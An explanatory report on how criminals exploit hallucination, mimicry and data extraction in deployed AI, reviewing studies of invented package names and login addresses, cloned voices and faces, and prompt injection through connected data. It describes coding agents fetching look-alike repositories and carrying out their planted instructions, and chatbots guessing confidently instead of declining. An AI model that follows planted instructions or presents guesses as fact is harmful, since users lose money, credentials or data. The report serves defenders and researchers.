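# Hallucination, Mimicry and Data Extraction as Attack Vectors Against Deployed AI

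## How an AI failure becomes a theft

Hallucination, mimicry and data extraction are three failures that criminals can exploit in deployed artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which are those already used by the public or a company's staff. A hallucination is output that a model invents and presents as fact, such as the address of a bank web page that does not exist. Mimicry is the use of a synthetic voice, face, text or document to pass as a particular person, organisation or product. Data extraction means getting an AI system to reveal information that its owner meant to keep private. The financial industry was early to draw up similar categories. Banks share intelligence on cyber threats through a body called FS-ISAC, which published *Adversarial AI Frameworks* in 2024. *Adversarial AI Frameworks* lists hallucination as a threat new with generative AI and data extraction as an older one.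 It lists deepfakes, which show real people saying or doing what they did not, as a familiar kind of attack that AI speeds up.

Hallucination, mimicry and data extraction are not thefts in themselves. A wrong web address, for example, costs nobody anything while nobody owns it. A loss occurs only when a system fails, a criminal is ready to profit from the failure, a person or software relies on the result, and money, identity or property changes hands.

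### Why language models invent names

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first stage of training, which fits the model to an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Spelling mistakes disappear as the model and its training data grow because spelling follows rules, but a pet's birthday is arbitrary and can't be predicted from text that doesn't state it.

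Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the technical paper behind that explanation, turned the point into a theorem. They imagine using the model to sort statements into valid and false, where half the statements are valid and half are random falsehoods. Let m be the share that it sorts wrongly, V the number of valid statements, E the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. The share of falsehoods in the model's own output is then at least

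2m − V/E − δ

When a birthday never appears in the training data, a model can only guess whether a given date is right, so m is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V/E is tiny, and the paper argues that δ is small after pretraining. The bound is therefore close to 1, so a model that names a date will nearly always name the wrong one, as common sense suggests. A less obvious result concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when every statement in the training data is correct.

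That describes a model fresh from pretraining. Later training could teach it to decline when it has no good answer, and partly does, but most tests reward guessing. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than declining. OpenAI compared two of its own models on a set of factual questions. The one that almost never declined got slightly more right (24% against 22%) and far more wrong (75% against 26%), yet it would rank first if only right answers counted. OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucination is inevitable, since a model can always abstain.

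Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism behind hallucination in one of the AI company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default leads the model to answer that it lacks information, and a second signal, which responds to familiar names, switches that circuit off. When the researchers forced the second signal on for an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", the model claimed quite consistently that he plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. These findings come from one fairly old model, and the researchers caution that their method captures only a fraction of its computation.

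Still, the finding applies to companies' web addresses. A large bank's name is widely known, but the address of its page for disputed card payments may appear in the training data once or never. As with spelling, web addresses follow patterns that a model learns easily, such as the brand name, perhaps a hyphen, and a word like "support". But which of the many well-formed addresses the bank actually owns is closer to a birthday, because the pattern doesn't reveal it. Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Hallucinations Create New Security Risks for Users* explains that the model predicts what a plausible address would look like and does not check that it exists.

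Programmers were the first to encounter criminal use of hallucinated names. They build software from packages, which are ready-made bundles of code downloaded by name, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. A criminal can publish a malicious package under the invented name. Willison (2025) relayed the name "slopsquatting" for this practice, and *Phantom Squatting*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, extends the idea to web addresses. The term "hallucination squatting" covers both. Someone registers a name that models tend to invent, and anyone who trusts the model is led to the registrant's package or site.

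### Invented answers and planted answers

A chatbot can also give out a criminal's phone number without inventing anything, by accurately repeating a planted answer. A planted answer is a false statement that someone puts on the web so that an AI system will find and repeat it.

*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes how criminals break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and publish documents there that list fake airline customer-service numbers. Google's AI summaries then present those numbers as the airlines' own. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity showed shoppers fraudulent stores. Those stores existed online, so the chatbots were again repeating false information rather than inventing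 it.

The distinction matters because search, the obvious cure for hallucination, can expose a model to planted answers. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that letting a model search before it answers substantially reduces hallucination, and recommends that developers make a search compulsory before an AI system fetches anything by name. A system that looks everything up will invent less but depend more on whether its search results are trustworthy.

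Responsibility is also less clear for planted answers. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that three Israeli researchers found planted contact details for 374 well-known brands and took their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google classed misleading AI output as outside its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. That is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from a single answer, but it is weaker here because anyone can inspect a planted page without querying a model.

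Sometimes nobody can tell whether a chatbot invented a phone number or copied it from a source. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because the two chatbots had given his private number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. Two companies' models are unlikely to have invented the same number independently, which suggests a shared source, but the cause remains unknown. No criminal seems to have been involved, and the callers lost only time because the number belonged to a bystander.

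### Copied voices and faces

Mimicry relies on a different technology, modern speech models that take a text and a short recording of somebody talking. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which a speaker encoder condenses the recording into a numerical description of the voice. A second component turns the text into a sequence of codes for speech in that voice, and a third turns the codes into sound. The system needs only three seconds of recording and can start producing sound in about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for a conversation. The Qwen team released the models for anyone to download.

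Current voice-cloning systems, unlike older ones, don't need training on each new speaker. This has good uses. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) tests cloned voices as training data for software that recognizes the speech of people with dysarthria, a speech disorder. A clone still tends to inherit the tone of its sample, so a flat recording can produce flat speech even when the words should sound alarmed. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) aims to fix this by taking the speaker's identity from the recording and the tone from the text.

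Face swapping puts one person's face on another's body while keeping the original pose and expression. Reenactment transfers one person's expressions to another's face, and lip-syncing generates mouth movements to match a soundtrack. According to *Why Fake?* (2026), early swapping tools also needed training on each individual, while later ones work on people they have never processed before. *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) adds the synthesis of entire faces. A synthesized face need not belong to a real person, so it is no use for impersonating a chief executive, but it could be used for an account in a made-up name.

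A fake voice may be used to deceive either a person, such as a relative or colleague who hears a familiar voice on the phone, or a verification system, such as a bank's voice check. The *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which presents a speech model, warns that voice cloning may enable both impersonation and attempts to fool speaker verification.

Attackers can also impersonate an AI product, which requires a brand that people trust but no synthetic voice or face. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that attackers used ChatGPT's feature for building custom chatbots to create a bogus model named "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT website, which led users to malicious software that could reach their files, screen, webcam and microphone. *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* (Markovic, 2026) describes criminals posing as Claude,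 ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to spread programs that steal information.

In most mimicry, the AI model that produces the fake works as designed, and the check at the receiving end fails. A clerk mistakes a fake voice for a real one, a bank's voice test accepts it, or a website lets a stranger's bot carry an official-sounding name.

### Where an assistant holds private data

An AI assistant can reveal private data from three places, which roughly match the categories of data in *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025): public text, retrieved material, and users' interactions with the system.

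A deployed assistant can leak data from three sources. The first is its training data. A model does not keep its training texts as files, but it can memorise passages well enough to reproduce them, and text from the web includes passwords and personal details that people posted by mistake. The second is whatever the owner has connected, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a shared drive. These records stay outside the model, and the assistant fetches them when a task requires them. The third is the current conversation, including any documents the user has uploaded. Connected files and conversations are exposed to prompt injection, in which the assistant treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

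Mireshghallah and Li found that by September 2025 all the major providers they examined trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, so what a user types in a chat can later become training data. They also reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. The rest covered leaks through agents (AI systems that act by opening pages or sending messages) and two other topics. Their complaint that agent leaks get too little attention seems fair, because a connected mailbox usually holds fresher and more useful secrets than a web page from years ago.

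### Following the chain

Suppose a customer of an imaginary bank asks an assistant where to dispute a card payment, and the assistant invents an address. A fraudster registered that address last month and put a copy of the bank's login page there. The customer types in a password, and the fraudster empties the account. Any one of four precautions could have prevented the theft. If the assistant had searched first, it would probably have found the real page. If the bank had registered the addresses that assistants were likely to invent, the fraudster could not have used this one. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* recommends this defence. If the customer had called the number printed on the card, they would never have seen the fake page. If the bank had held the unusual transfer, the money would not have left the account. The customer could also be software. Unit 42 notes that agents open addresses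 that models generate, and that developers copy them into working code, often without checking.

A theft by mimicry starts with the criminal, who clones a managing director's voice from a recorded talk and opens an account to receive the money. The criminal then uses the clone to phone the accounts department and ask for an urgent payment. The firm relies informally on staff knowing the boss's voice, so a clerk sends the money. The criminal would have had nothing to copy if the director's voice had never been public, and the clerk would have reached the real director by ringing back on the number in the staff directory. A rule that a second person must approve new payees would also have stopped the payment, and failing that, the bank might have frozen the money on arrival.

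Data extraction adds a party who may never touch the AI system. A letting agency, for example, might connect its assistant to a mailbox full of tenants' identity documents. An outsider gets the assistant to disclose one tenant's file and applies for a loan in her name. The lender relies on the stolen details, and the tenant later discovers the debt. The agency could have prevented this by keeping the documents out of the assistant's reach. If the outsider had been merely curious, the tenant would have lost some privacy but no money. The lender could have required a liveness check, which tests whether a face or voice comes from a person present at that moment. Even after approving the loan, it could have confirmed the application with the tenant before paying out. Small facts can be enough to start such a theft. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of someone's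 cat in a comment in a web page's code, and pets' names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

In a real case described by Couch-Friedman, the fraud succeeded at every step until the payment. Marcia Hannon was rearranging flights for a group of six travellers in their seventies and eighties, and called a number that Google displayed for Swiss International Air Lines. A fraudster answered. She signed the form he sent and approved the charge. It was for $4,500, payable to a merchant with no connection to the airline, but American Express flagged the payment and stopped it.

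Stopping one step of an attack prevents the loss that depends on it but may leave others possible. For example, blocking a payment does not recover a password the victim has already entered, and a bank that registers one invented web address protects only that address.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most studies observe only one or two of the links between an AI failure and a theft. Some measure how often a model fails, for example by inventing an address or repeating a passage from its training data, but not how many people acted on the output. Controlled experiments vary one condition, such as whether listeners hear a real voice or a clone, and hold the others fixed, so they can show what makes a failure more or less likely. However, participants who expect a fake may listen more carefully than a busy clerk would.

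A demonstration, in which researchers get a deployed system to fail, proves that an attack is possible. It doesn't show how often the attack works, because nobody reports the failed attempts. Field observations show that criminals are trying an attack. For example, the planted phone numbers for 374 brands are evidence of active attackers, but they don't show how many people called and paid. Only case reports and loss statistics record the resulting thefts. Case reports can trace each step from the AI failure to the theft, but they are skewed towards dramatic and well-documented cases. Loss statistics cover many more victims, but they depend on what those victims noticed and chose to report, and someone who loses money to a voice on the phone may never learn whether a machine produced it.

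## Measurements of invented names and addresses

Researchers have counted invented names most thoroughly in software, because they can easily check whether a public registry lists a package name. Python programmers download packages from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. Anybody with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

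### Invented software packages

The standard reference is Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues' *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). They gave 16 models about 19,200 programming questions for each language and collected 576,000 code samples. Half the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The packages a program needs can't be reliably identified from its code alone, so the researchers took names from any installation commands in an answer, then asked the same model which packages the code and the original task would require. They checked every name against January 2024 copies of the two registries.

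The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 cases (19.7%) the package did not exist. Those cases covered 205,474 distinct names. The commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented packages at an average rate of 5.2%, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The best open model's rate was 13.6%, much higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.6%. These figures may be slightly low, because an invented name that somebody had already registered would have counted as real.

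Most of the invented names were not misspellings of real ones. In Python, 13.4% came within two characters of a real package name, and almost half were six or more characters away. A registry that blocked only near-copies of existing names would therefore miss most of them. About 9% of the invented names were real JavaScript packages that the model had suggested for Python code, and 0.17% were packages that no longer existed.

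### Why recurrence matters more than the average

A criminal who registers an invented name gains nothing unless a model gives the same name to somebody else. Suppose two models each invent 5% of the packages they name. The first invents a new name every time, so one registration matches at most one of its next thousand inventions. The second reuses the same ten names equally often, so one registration matches about a hundred, which makes this model a far better target despite the identical rate.

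Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. These percentages apply only to names that a model had already invented once, not to all answers. The repeats also used identical wording, but two programmers would seldom phrase a request the same way.

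Still, the result shows that most invented names are not random slips. Models choose each word partly at random, and increasing the randomness did produce more invented packages. But restricting the models to their most likely words did not reduce the number, and on average slightly increased it. Often the invented name is the model's best guess. In an early example, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a recurring invented name, and it drew 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.

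Recurrence also helps defenders. A registry can find the names that models repeatedly invent and block them before anyone else registers them. This would not work if models invented a different name every time.

### Newer models and shared names

In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that 0.22% to 46.15% of prompts led to at least one invented package, depending on the model, its size and the programming language. Spracklen's method counts the share of packages that are invented, so an answer with one fake package out of ten has a 10% rate by that method but counts as a failed prompt in *Importing Phantoms*. Some of the prompts asked for five libraries (collections of ready-made code), which could lead a model to invent names to reach that number.

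Both studies tested models that are now old. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put Spracklen's questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, invented 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among leading models. All five did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of what Spracklen found, and the reasons are still guesswork.

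Small models still invent package names more often than the leading companies' models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% in Python across eight models. One of them, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named. People run models of this size on their own computers, and the risk to those users cannot be reliably estimated from results for the leading companies' products.

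Differences of a few percentage points between studies may come from the counting method. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. These were later corrected, mostly because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another inside a program, and the first count had treated some names used in correct code as inventions. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, treating modules that come with Python as missing packages would have raised the average from 24.7% to 32.3%.

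The newer data also show that names invented by several models can account for a large share of invented mentions. In Spracklen's study, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, so a criminal using one of them would have to know which model a victim uses. But that percentage counts a name that appeared once the same as one that appeared hundreds of times. In Churilov's study, all five models invented the same 104 names, which were less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). A criminal who registered one of these names could reach customers of several AI companies.

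Registry rules already block registration of some of these names. Churilov sent an earlier list to PyPI's security team, which reported that PyPI's rules left 41 of the more than 100 Python names open to registration. Within six months, people had registered only about 1% of all the invented names, and at least one of the registrants uploaded malware.

### Login addresses

There is far less evidence on invented web addresses, where the likely victim is a bank customer rather than a programmer. The best-known test is in Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Netcraft sells protection against phishing, which means luring people to a fake page that steals their passwords. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* relayed Netcraft's warning in July 2025.

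Netcraft's researchers asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands' websites, wording the questions as an ordinary user who had lost a bookmark would. The answers contained 97 distinct domains (the part of a web address that can be registered, such as example.com). The right brand owned 64 of them. Another 28 were unregistered, parked (registered but unused) or empty, and five belonged to unrelated businesses, so 34% of the domains were outside the brands' control.

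Netcraft's 34% is a share of distinct domains, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one user in three could land on a site that the brand doesn't own. Each domain counts once, whether the models gave it fifty times or a single time. If the models usually gave the right domain and made varied mistakes, the share of misled users would be much lower. Netcraft doesn't say how often each domain appeared. A criminal also couldn't have claimed all 28 inactive domains, because the parked ones already had owners.

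The finding that regional banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands is more useful. It fits the theory that models guess when a fact is rare in their training data, and it means the problem most affects institutions with small security teams. Netcraft advises against registering likely addresses in advance because it considers the variations endless. It recommends monitoring and takedowns instead, both of which it sells. But if models repeat invented addresses as they repeat invented package names, registering a fairly short list might cover much of the risk. This matters in practice, since Unit 42 has found criminals registering domains that models invent for real brands.

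### Names that agents fetch for themselves

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* covers a more dangerous case, in which software acts on the invented name. Programmers share projects on GitHub in folders called repositories, and a repository's address combines its owner's name with the project's. People tend to remember only the project's name, so when they tell a coding assistant to clone (download a copy of) the repository, the model has to supply the owner's name.

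The researchers asked six models for a command to clone each of ten popular projects from 2025 and five famous ones from 2013 to 2018, with 100 requests per model and project. The models got the address wrong 92.4% of the time for the new projects and 0.9% for the old ones. In most cases, the new projects appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered them.

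Criminals can use only some of the wrong addresses. Some answers named a real but unrelated owner, and others contained a placeholder such as "username". In 27% of requests for the new projects, the model gave an owner that did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered that name. This figure is a better measure of exposure to hallucination squatting than the 92.4%.

The researchers ran a second set of trials on skills, which are add-ons for personal assistants such as OpenClaw. In 127 of 140 trials, the assistant chose a name that a stranger could have registered instead of the skill's real name. The trials covered only 14 skills from a marketplace of more than 56,000, and the researchers picked them because their names looked easy to get wrong. Even among those 14, the failure rate ranged from two in ten trials to all ten.

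The paper's headline figures should therefore be read with care. Its abstract gives rates of "up to 85%" for cloning and "up to 100%" for installing skills. An "up to" figure is the worst result among the conditions tested, and the average across them may be far lower. The 85% is also puzzling, because four of the six models averaged above 95% on the new projects. The pooled average for all 15 projects is about 62%, but it mostly reflects the decision to test ten new projects and five old ones. Real users ask for some other mix, which the study didn't measure.

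The errors carried over from one model to another. For one popular skill, four models chose the same wrong name in 38 of 40 trials. When the researchers kept the model fixed and tested three skills on three assistants, 85 of 90 trials ended at a name open to registration.

Agents make these errors more dangerous because they remove a human check. A programmer may look up a suggested package and find that it appeared last week, and a customer may notice an odd web address. An agent can turn a project's name into an address, download the files and follow instructions inside them before anybody has seen the address. In controlled tests on the researchers' own machines, six coding assistants fetched a look-alike repository and carried out its planted instructions in 20% to 65% of trials. Some did this after a single request, and others only after the user asked an ordinary follow-up question,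 such as how to run the project.

ClawHub, the skills marketplace, objected that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because the marketplace scans new skills and blocks malicious ones. The objection is fair, since the researchers published only harmless copies and never tested an attack against those scans. The researchers reply that other studies have found such scans easy to get around. ClawHub also accepted that wrong names are a risk and said it was considering reserving the riskiest ones.

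### Guessing when a model doesn't know

A model that lacks a fact can do no harm by saying so. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess instead. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm updated it in October 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

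wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate excludes correct answers. The lowest rate is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. At the high end, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% at maximum effort, as Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while a second answers 20% correctly and guesses wrongly on an eighth of the rest. Their hallucination rates are 50% and 12.5%, but both give false answers to 10% of all questions.

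Each study in this field calculates its percentages with a different denominator, so a model with a higher percentage in one study is not necessarily worse than a model with a lower percentage in another.

| Source | What counts as a failure | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Invented package | All packages named | 5.2% commercial, 21.7% open |
| Krishna and colleagues | At least one invented package | All prompts | 0.22% to 46.15% |
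| Churilov | Invented package | All packages named | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Churilov | At least one invented package | All answers | 2.2% to 3.4% |
| Netcraft | Domain not owned by the brand | Distinct domains given | 34% |
| *Beware of Agentic Botnets* | Wrong repository address | Requests for ten new projects | 92.4% |
| Artificial Analysis | Wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly | 4% to 59% |

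Measuring the rate per answer instead of per package named can reverse a ranking. Of Churilov's five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented names per package named and the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. A company choosing a coding assistant would want to know how often its staff receive a bad name, which is closer to the rate per answer, and whether the model produces usable code.

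### Whether better models will end the problem

There is a reasonable case that models will invent fewer names as they improve. In Spracklen's study, the models that invented the fewest packages were also the best at writing code, and the best open models have improved greatly since then. Models' general knowledge has improved too. When Artificial Analysis published its knowledge test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The most accurate model now answers 79% of questions correctly, on a version of the test from which the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

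But the leading models have hardly improved on package names. GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.59% in 2024, and the best of Churilov's models invented 3.63% in 2026. The comparison is rough because Spracklen's team asked each model which packages it needed, while Churilov took the names from the code and applied stricter rules for what counts as invented. Churilov also did not test any model as strong as the best of late 2026, and the newer models may have been trained on the old questions, which would lower their measured rates. Still, the figures show no steady decline towards zero, which should have been visible over two years.

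A more basic obstacle is that new names keep appearing, and no model can recall the owner of a project created after its training ended. It can only look the name up, decline or guess. Astra is among the strongest models available, so the spread from 4% to 59% suggests that how often a model guesses depends at least as much on how a company trains it as on how capable it is. A company could already train its model to decline more often, though users may not like that.

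Looking names up works much better than relying on a model's memory. In trials with the coding assistant Cursor CLI, *Beware of Agentic Botnets* found that 93.4% of repository addresses were correct when the assistant searched the web first. Without a search, only four out of 442 were correct. The researchers didn't assign searches at random, so differences between the requests could explain part of the gap, but it is too large for them to be the main explanation. With smaller models, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* cut the invention rate in Python from 24.7% to 11.5% by supplying relevant information before the model answered.

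Assistants don't always search before giving an address. Cursor CLI skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address, and whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request. One version of Claude gave the right address for a new project every time it searched and a wrong one every time it didn't. Requiring a search would prevent such lapses, but searching still failed about half the time for one project whose name resembled others. Artificial Analysis points out that a model has to know what to search for.

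Checking that a package exists protects people only while nobody has registered the invented name. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues warn in *Package Hallucinations* (2025) that once a criminal registers it, the check passes and the malicious package installs. *PackMonitor* (2026), which aims to eliminate invented packages by monitoring names as the model writes them, has the same weakness if its list of permitted names mirrors the registry. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) ran 300 prompts through coding models on local computers and found that half of the names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as poor-quality look-alikes of well-known projects. Not every look-alike is malicious, but an existence check would have let all of them through, so catching them required a second check that judged each package by its name and registry details.

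A safer lookup confirms that the package, page or repository is the one the user meant. An assistant could take a bank's login address from a list the bank supplies, and a company can let its assistant install only packages that staff have approved. Someone then has to keep the list of approved packages up to date, and programmers have to wait when they need a new one, but the list won't include a name that a criminal has just registered.

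## Experiments on detecting cloned voices and faces

Most experiments on mimicry test how well people can judge by ear whether a voice is genuine, because a clerk who gets a call from someone claiming to be the managing director has no registry to check the voice against. The task combines two skills, recognising whose voice it is and noticing that a machine produced it. A clone may sound just like the director but slightly mechanical, or perfectly human but like somebody else.

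### Judging by ear

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested the two skills on separate groups. They cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were synthetic. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same person" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median was 83%. For two different people with similar voices, it was 11%, which shows that listeners were not simply answering "same person" for every pair.

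In the second experiment, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or synthetic. Half the clips were clones, so guessing would score 50%. On average, listeners recognised 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. That is clearly better than guessing, but a bank could hardly rely on it, because at these rates it would accept about four in ten clones and reject a third of its real customers.

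A larger study found a lower figure for identity. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 celebrities. When listeners compared a clone with a real recording of the same celebrity, 59% of responses were "same person". When both recordings were real and came from the same celebrity, the figure was only ten points higher, at 69%. For two different celebrities of the same sex, age group and accent, it was 26%. Tang and Groh used recordings from different interviews, and a person's voice varies between occasions, whereas Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips for a single dataset. How often listeners mistake a clone for the real person therefore depends a good deal on which real recording they compare it with.

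Most of these listeners didn't know the speakers. Even when the speakers were celebrities, listeners failed to name them in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials. A clerk, by contrast, may have heard the director every week for years. There is little evidence on whether such familiarity helps, and it is discouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies. In one, researchers cloned the voice of a professor whom the participants knew, and participants judged the clone correctly only 37% of the time. A result from one professor is weak evidence, but a firm shouldn't assume that its staff could tell the boss's real voice from a copy.

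Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could barely tell clones from real voices. They played 50 British residents one sentence from each of 40 real speakers and 40 clones. Listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference that could be chance. In a repeat with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. Lavan's clones may have been harder to detect than Barrington's because the researchers removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every recording, real or cloned. Barrington's listeners often mentioned breathing and background noise as clues, although using them didn't consistently help.

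### Doubting real voices

Lavan and colleagues also found, though they hadn't set out to test it, that listeners were less likely to recognize human recordings as human when they heard them among clones. Listeners called the recordings human 62% of the time among clones, but 81% of the time in a parallel experiment that mixed the same 40 recordings with generic synthetic voices, which copy nobody in particular and sound more artificial. The convincing clones had probably made listeners suspicious of every voice.

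*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people judged speech clips as real or fake, and compares the results with a 2021 version. Players spotted 71% of the fakes, almost the same as the 73% in 2021, but recognised only 64% of the real speech, down from 73%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical of recorded voices in general. That is plausible, but some of the real clips came from a collection that did not exist in 2021, which may explain part of the drop.

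The steady result for fakes offers limited reassurance because many of the 138 speech systems in the 2026 game were old-fashioned. Players caught 75% of fakes from one older family of systems but only 61% of those from commercial services, which criminals can buy. The share caught in Barrington's experiment was also 61%.

Studies disagree on whether people more often mistake fake speech for real or real speech for fake. Müller and Choong's players identified fakes more accurately than real speech. Barrington's study found the opposite, and *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), with 47 American listeners, also reports the highest accuracy on authentic speech and the lowest on synthetic speech. Trusting a fake exposes people to fraud, but doubting a real voice can also do harm, as when a parent hangs up on a child who is in trouble.

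### Faces, and the average over all studies

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, covering sound, images, text and video. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 49% to 62%. That range includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so the pooled data don't establish whether people do better than chance. For audio alone, average accuracy was 62%, but this figure rests on eight results, and its interval of 38% to 83% is too wide to support a conclusion.

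The data on still faces are more reliable. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average of 56.1%, significantly above chance. The two averages are nearly identical, and the conclusions differ only because the second estimate is more precise. Neither level of performance would be much use to someone checking identities.

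Profile pictures and identity photographs show only a still face, while a video call also gives the viewer movement and speech, which may help them spot a fake. Diel and colleagues report 57% accuracy for video and 53% for images, though the ranges overlap heavily. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study of fabricated political speeches in which people were right at least 80% of the time. They add that politicians are unusually familiar and speak in a recognisable style, so the figure probably doesn't extend to a video call from a finance director.

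In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had the same participants judge both faces and voices. The participants did better than chance on both, but being good at one did not carry over to the other. A company that wants to assign sensitive calls to the employees who are best at detecting fakes would at least have to test for the two skills separately.

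Training improves detection slightly or not at all. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not improve their answers. Feedback seems more useful. Müller and Choong's players, who learned the right answer after every clip, scored 67% in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds scored 71%, and further practice made no difference. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players quitting. In Diel's pooled data, experiments that tried to help people, for example with feedback or AI support, averaged 65%.

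### What a quiet test leaves out

In a fraudulent call, unlike in any of these tests, the victim usually has no reason to expect a fake, and the caller presses for an immediate decision. Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse when they are not focusing on the voice. Gohsen and colleagues tested mild distraction and found no general effect. Their 30 participants listened to real and cloned newsreaders while doing a simple memory task, and their accuracy mostly held up. It improved when they watched related news footage instead. But a memory task is much less distressing than hearing a relative say there has been an accident, and no ethics board would approve a realistic test.

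A person on the phone, however, can talk back, unlike a participant in a listening test, who has to judge a few seconds of speech. Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge in Barrington's main experiment. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for clips of people reading aloud and 77% for clips of people speaking freely. The researchers therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. They call the evidence provisional because the unscripted clips also tended to be longer. Their clones also repeated answers that real people had given, whereas a fraudster's system would have to invent its own, which could make it easier or harder to detect.

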